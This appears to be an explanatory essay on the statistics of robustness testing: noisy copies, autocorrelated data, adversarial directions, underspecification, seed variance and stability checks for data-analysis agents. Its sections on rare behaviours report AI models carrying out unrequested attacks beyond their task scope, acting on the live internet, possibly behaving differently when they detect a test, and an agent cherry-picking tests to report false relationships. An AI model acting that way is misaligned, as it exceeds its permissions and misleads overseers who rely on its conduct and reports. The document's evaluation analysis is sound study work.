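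Adding noise to a training example does not make it independent of the model, and noisy copies of one example also depend on each other. Suppose a tester makes 100 noisy copies of each of 50 images and averages an error measure over all 5,000 copies. If the measure has a variance of 1 between images and 1 between copies of the same image, the average has a variance of 1/50 + 1/5,000 = 0.0202. With 5,000 different images and one copy of each, the variance would be 2/5,000 = 0.0004. The 5,000 copies therefore give an average only about as precise as 99 new images with one copy each. Making more copies of the same 50 images would hardly improve the precision, because it reduces only the smaller term.

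### Dependent data

The original data may be dependent as well. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, and today's temperature is usually close to yesterday's. A simple model of such data is the first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous value plus a fresh random error. If the multiple is 0.9, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, values two steps apart have a correlation of 0.9², and so on. All these correlations add to the variance of the mean:

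variance of the mean ≈ (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …)] = (σ²/n) × (1 + 2 × 9) = 19σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance of a single value. The mean of 1,000 such values is as uncertain as the mean of about 53 independent values (1,000/19).

The ordinary bootstrap draws single values at random, which destroys the correlation between them. It therefore estimates the variance as σ²/n, which is 19 times too small, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 35% of the time. The little bootstrap has the same flaw if it adds independent noise to targets whose real errors are correlated. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 shift the mean of 1,000 targets by about 0.03, while autoregressive errors of the same size shift it by about 0.14.

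The usual remedy is block resampling, which draws whole stretches of consecutive values with replacement and joins them until the new series is as long as the old one. This preserves correlations within each block but loses those across the joins. For the series above, blocks of 10 values multiply the variance by about 7 instead of the correct 19. Blocks of 50 give about 15, and blocks of 100 about 17. But 1,000 values contain only ten separate blocks of 100, so an estimate from blocks that long is very uncertain.

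Dependence also undermines testing on held-out data. If an analyst holds out random points from this series, most of them will have both neighbours in the training set. A model can predict such a point by interpolating between its neighbours, with an error variance of about 10% of σ². For a point 50 steps beyond the end of the series, even the best model would have an error variance of almost σ². If the model has to predict the future, the analyst should hold out the end of the series and leave a gap between it and the training data.

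### Random noise and the worst direction

Independent draws of noise can still miss the disturbances that matter. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 input values. Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes and an image lies 5 units from the boundary between them. If a tester adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit to every value, the typical length of the noise is √3,072, or about 55 units, which is 11 times the distance to the boundary.

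Yet the noise almost never changes the predicted class, because only movement at right angles to the boundary can take the image across it. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 1 and about a 3 in 10 million chance of carrying the image across. A tester would need about 10 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crossing.

An adversary can choose the direction, so it needs only the 5 units. If the classifier weights all the inputs equally, the adversary can change the class by moving each value by 0.09 units. Random noise would need a typical length of about 119 units, 24 times the length of the adversary's disturbance, to cross the boundary even 1% of the time.

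The tester could have learned more from the same noise by recording the classifier's raw score instead of counting changes of class. If the score is 10 above the boundary and the noise gives it a standard deviation of 2, the boundary is 5 standard deviations away. For a linear classifier, that is exactly how far an adversary has to move the image. For a deep network, the calculation holds only where the network is approximately linear, and an adversary may find a shorter route.

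The direction of a change in the inputs matters even when nobody is attacking the model. A new camera, for example, may change every image in much the same way, so the changes do not average out. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) analyse this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, using simple networks with a random first layer and a trained second layer. They chose a shift that was small compared with the inputs and applied it to every test input. The shift roughly tripled the error of the network they had designed it for, but hardly affected another network that differed only in its random first layer. The two networks had the same error on ordinary data.

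### How many runs reveal a rare behaviour

Repeated runs of a language model can miss a behaviour simply because it is rare. If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, all n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3/p.

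In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported how often three OpenAI models carried out unrequested attacks on simulated targets outside the scope of their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

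For Astra, ln 0.05 / ln 0.708 is 8.7, so a tester needs 9 runs. For Sol, the result is 46.04, so the tester needs 47. With five runs, the tester would miss Sol's behaviour 72% of the time. The tester needs 2,995 runs for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and about 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000. At a million runs a day, even the rarer behaviour would occur about 100 times daily.

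By the same formula, a behaviour that never appears in 90 runs could still have a true rate as high as 3.3% at the 95% confidence level. AISI's optstop tool continues an evaluation where the uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Stability can be misleading when a behaviour is rare, because a series of zeros looks stable from the start. At Sol's rate, the first 20 runs would all be zeros 27% of the time.

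The rule also assumes that every run has the same probability of showing the behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's report, describes tests across 90 scenarios, and the probability may differ between them. In the extreme case, Astra would attack every time in 29.2% of the scenarios and never in the rest. One run in each of nine randomly chosen scenarios would then reveal the behaviour 96% of the time, compared with only 29% for nine runs in a single randomly chosen scenario. When scenarios differ this much, adding new ones is better than repeating the same ones.

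Pooling models causes a similar problem. In an earlier incident, AISI ran one cyber-security challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs. The pooled rate of 8.2% suggests that 36 runs are enough to observe such behaviour. But 17 of the 19 recorded actions came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so 36 runs would probably be too few for the others.

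### Rates that depend on the choice of test cases

A measured rate applies to the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this kind of activity, and it thinks they would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. After AISI clarified in the instructions which parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. Help Net Security reports that AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs that its environment is not real.

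OpenAI ranks the two models the other way round. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two results are compatible because AISI tested for one kind of failure and drew on past incidents, while OpenAI counted many kinds of misbehaviour in tasks closer to its own daily work.

The difference limits what testers can learn by disturbing test cases to imitate new ones. Rewording AISI's scenarios would produce more cases like AISI's, and the same is true of OpenAI's tasks. However many variants testers added to one set, they could not tell from it how the models rank on the other.

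### Errors that every retrained model shares

Retraining a model from different random starts doesn't necessarily avoid these problems, because the new models all learn from the same data and can share a false cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious ones. They call this a structural failure, because the ink does help to predict the label in the training data. It would also help any other network trained on those images.

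An error that every retrained model makes counts as bias, so the variance between the models does not reveal it. Agreement between the models does not prove that they are correct, just as stability does not prove that a clustering is correct and consistency does not prove that a language model's answer is.

### Models that agree on the test data and differ elsewhere

The opposite problem occurs when the training data don't determine how a model should behave in situations outside those data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training source. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, although they may behave differently once deployed.

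Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day could come from β = 0.3 and D = 5, or from β = 0.15 and D = 20. With the first pair, infections peak at about 6% of the population, and with the second at about 30%.

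D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D. An analyst who added a little noise to the early counts and refitted the model from the same starting value would probably get nearly the same forecast every time. The forecast would look reliable even though the data did not determine the peak.

They found similar ambiguity in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one pretrained version. The table shows each group's average accuracy and the standard deviation among its members, both in percentage points. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

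| Test images | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, average | BiT, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The ResNets' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would perform best on altered images, so a developer could not have identified those copies with the usual test.

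The average loss of accuracy matters as much as the spread between copies. Pixelation lowered the ResNets' accuracy by an average of 56 points, with a spread of 2.4. Most of the damage was therefore common to all the copies, and a tester who looked only at the spread would miss it.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. These networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are dated, but the reasoning applies to any model whose training leaves some of its behaviour undetermined.

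### Differences between training runs

Developers of frontier language models usually train each model only once at full scale, so they don't measure how much the model would vary if retrained. Repeating only the last stage of training, as D'Amour and colleagues did with BiT, misses any differences that arise during pretraining.

Their experiments with BERT, a language model from 2018, suggest that such differences can matter. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models performed about equally well, and their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. But the models differed widely in how closely they associated occupations with gender. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Both the pretraining seed and the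 fine-tuning seed influenced the result.

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can retrain them thousands of times. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the random seed. At the longest training length, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. A gap that large looks like a real difference in quality between two models.

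Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and selected the quarter of training runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs were only 0.02 percentage points better than average, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with the test images.

The explanation is that the networks' errors on different images were nearly independent. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test image i. With independent errors and n test images,

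variance of test accuracy = (1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. Only the excess over the prediction, √(0.149² − 0.145²) or about 0.034, reflects real differences in quality. This agrees with the 0.033 that Jordan reports from unrounded figures.

The method gave very different results in other settings. The table shows standard deviations between runs, in percentage points. The two BERT models were fine-tuned 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases.

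| Training | Spread on the test set | Estimated spread in true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes through the data | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuning | 2.24 | 2.08 |

With the fully trained image network, picking the run that scores best on the test set would only fit chance features of that set. BERT-Large's fine-tuning was unstable, so picking its best run would give a model that is better beyond the test set too. Interpreting the raw spread in scores therefore requires first separating chance differences on the test set from real differences in model quality.

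Real differences between networks also appeared when the test data differed from the training data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a true spread of 0.034 points on ordinary images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan says the reason is unknown, but underspecification is a plausible explanation, since training on photographs doesn't determine how a network should classify sketches.

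As with reworded prompts, accuracy can stay the same while individual answers differ. D'Amour and colleagues found that two ResNet-50s typically disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images, although their overall accuracies were almost the same. Jordan's results suggest that a second training run of a large model might score about the same on familiar tests, but the networks tested were too small and too different from large models to confirm this. The results also give no reason to expect the two runs to behave the same on unfamiliar inputs.

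### Reweighting the disturbed examples

One way to repair a noise test is to correct for the fact that disturbed examples are not a random sample. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, do this to check whether a model has overfitted to a set of labelled images, such as a test set that researchers have reused for years. Their method has four steps:

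1. Leave every misclassified image as it is.
2. For every correctly classified image, search for a shift of up to 5 pixels in each direction that makes the model misclassify it. If several shifts do, use the one that produces the most confident mistake.
3. Count the errors on the resulting images, but give an error on image x a weight of 1/(1 + n(x)), where n(x) is the number of neighbouring images that the search would turn into x.
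4. Compare the weighted error rate with the ordinary one. If the model is independent of the images, both have the same expected value, so a large gap is evidence of dependence.

Suppose there are only ten possible images, all equally likely, and the model misclassifies one of them, A. The true error rate is 10%. Three of the other images turn into A when shifted, so errors on A have a weight of 1/4. In a large independent sample, 40% of the images are A after the search, and the weighted error rate is 40% × 1/4 = 10%, which matches the true rate.

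Now suppose developers have tuned the model until it makes no mistakes on their test set, which contains the other nine images. The ordinary error rate is 0, but the search still turns three of the nine into A, so the weighted error rate is (3 × 1/4)/9 = 8.3%. The developers can detect the overfitting from the difference between the two rates, without any new images.

The weights are correct only if a shift never changes an image's true class and the shifted image is as likely to occur as the original. This rules out datasets whose objects are always centred, such as MNIST and, according to Werpachowski and colleagues, CIFAR-10. The method also assumes that the labels contain no errors.

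Werpachowski and colleagues first applied the test to a VGG16 network and its own ImageNet training images, where they expected to find dependence. Using all of the roughly 1.27 million images, the test detected dependence at a confidence level of 99.9994%. It did not detect dependence when they used random shifts or the smallest shift that caused an error. Unbiased weights are not enough, because random shifts cause too few mistakes to create a clear gap.

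Werpachowski and colleagues found no evidence of overfitting to the ImageNet test set, either in VGG16 or in 120 retrained copies of ResNet-50. This is weak reassurance, because their test also failed to detect VGG16's overfitting to the *training* images when it used a sample about as small as the test set. They acknowledge that the test may have been too weak.

### Justifying each disturbance

Reweighting requires knowing exactly how likely each disturbed example is, and this is rarely known in applications. The statistician Bin Yu and her collaborators have a less technical requirement, that analysts justify every disturbance. Their framework is called predictability, computability and stability. *Veridical Deep Learning in Hard Regimes* (Zane, 2026) describes how analysts using it check their setup against reality, disturb the data, the model and their own decisions in reasonable ways,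 and report only the conclusions that survive. Computability means the checks are explicit, reproducible and practical to repeat.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane et al., 2026) applies the framework to AI agents that analyse data on their own. The researchers gave GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, 11 data sets with a yes-or-no question about each. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

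They used five disturbances, each intended to expose a particular weakness but not to affect a competent analyst:

- adding irrelevant columns, which might distract the agent
- replacing the column names with neutral ones, in case the agent relies on what it already knows about the subject
- shuffling the column names while leaving their descriptions correct
- stating a strong belief that the answer is yes, in case the agent tends to agree with users
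- stating a strong belief that the answer is no, for the same reason

Twenty runs of each gave 100 answers per data set. The researchers then collected another 100 after shuffling the values within every column, which removes all relationships from the data. An agent that responds to evidence should answer differently in the two cases.

The "Yes check" tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The "Overlap check" compares the distributions of answers on the real and shuffled data. It measures the area that lies under both curves, which is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The agent passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

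Five data sets passed both checks and five failed both. On one about Californian schools, the agent leaned towards yes with an average of 55.8, but the overlap was 0.28. One about mortgages had a lower average of 53.5 but passed both checks, with an overlap of 0.10. The average alone would have made the conclusion about schools look stronger, although it was less trustworthy.

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" is not well supported for 6 of the 11 data sets. The agent may still have usually been right about these, because its average answer was below 50 for the five that failed both checks, and "no" may well be correct for them. Relying on a single run is risky, because every data set had at least one run that answered "yes". Most of the classifications settled within five runs, but the three most ambiguous data sets needed far more.

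Asking an agent how stable a conclusion was did not replace the checks. Its estimates of how often a repeated analysis would give a more positive answer correlated with the actual frequency at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. In some runs on shuffled data, the agent reported a strong relationship because it misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable result.

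The 100 answers may not be independent, since each disturbance contributes 20 of them. If answers under the same disturbance had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of their average would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the 100 runs would carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. The researchers tested the assumption that the answers under all five disturbances have the same distribution, and the appendices to Zane compare bootstraps with and without blocks.

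Some of the justifications are also open to dispute. Shuffled column names, which tended to change the agent's conclusions most, could mislead a careful person who trusted them. Rewolinski and colleagues accept that leading statements can mislead people too. They added the comparison with shuffled data because a conclusion can stay the same under every disturbance and still be biased.

That comparison also depends on the choice of disturbance. Shuffling every column sets a low standard, because any detectable relationship, however small, counts as a signal. When the researchers instead compared the answers with those for artificial data in which a weak relationship explained 1% of the variation, the mortgage data and a data set on football referees no longer passed both checks. Before choosing the disturbance, an analyst therefore has to decide how large an effect would matter.
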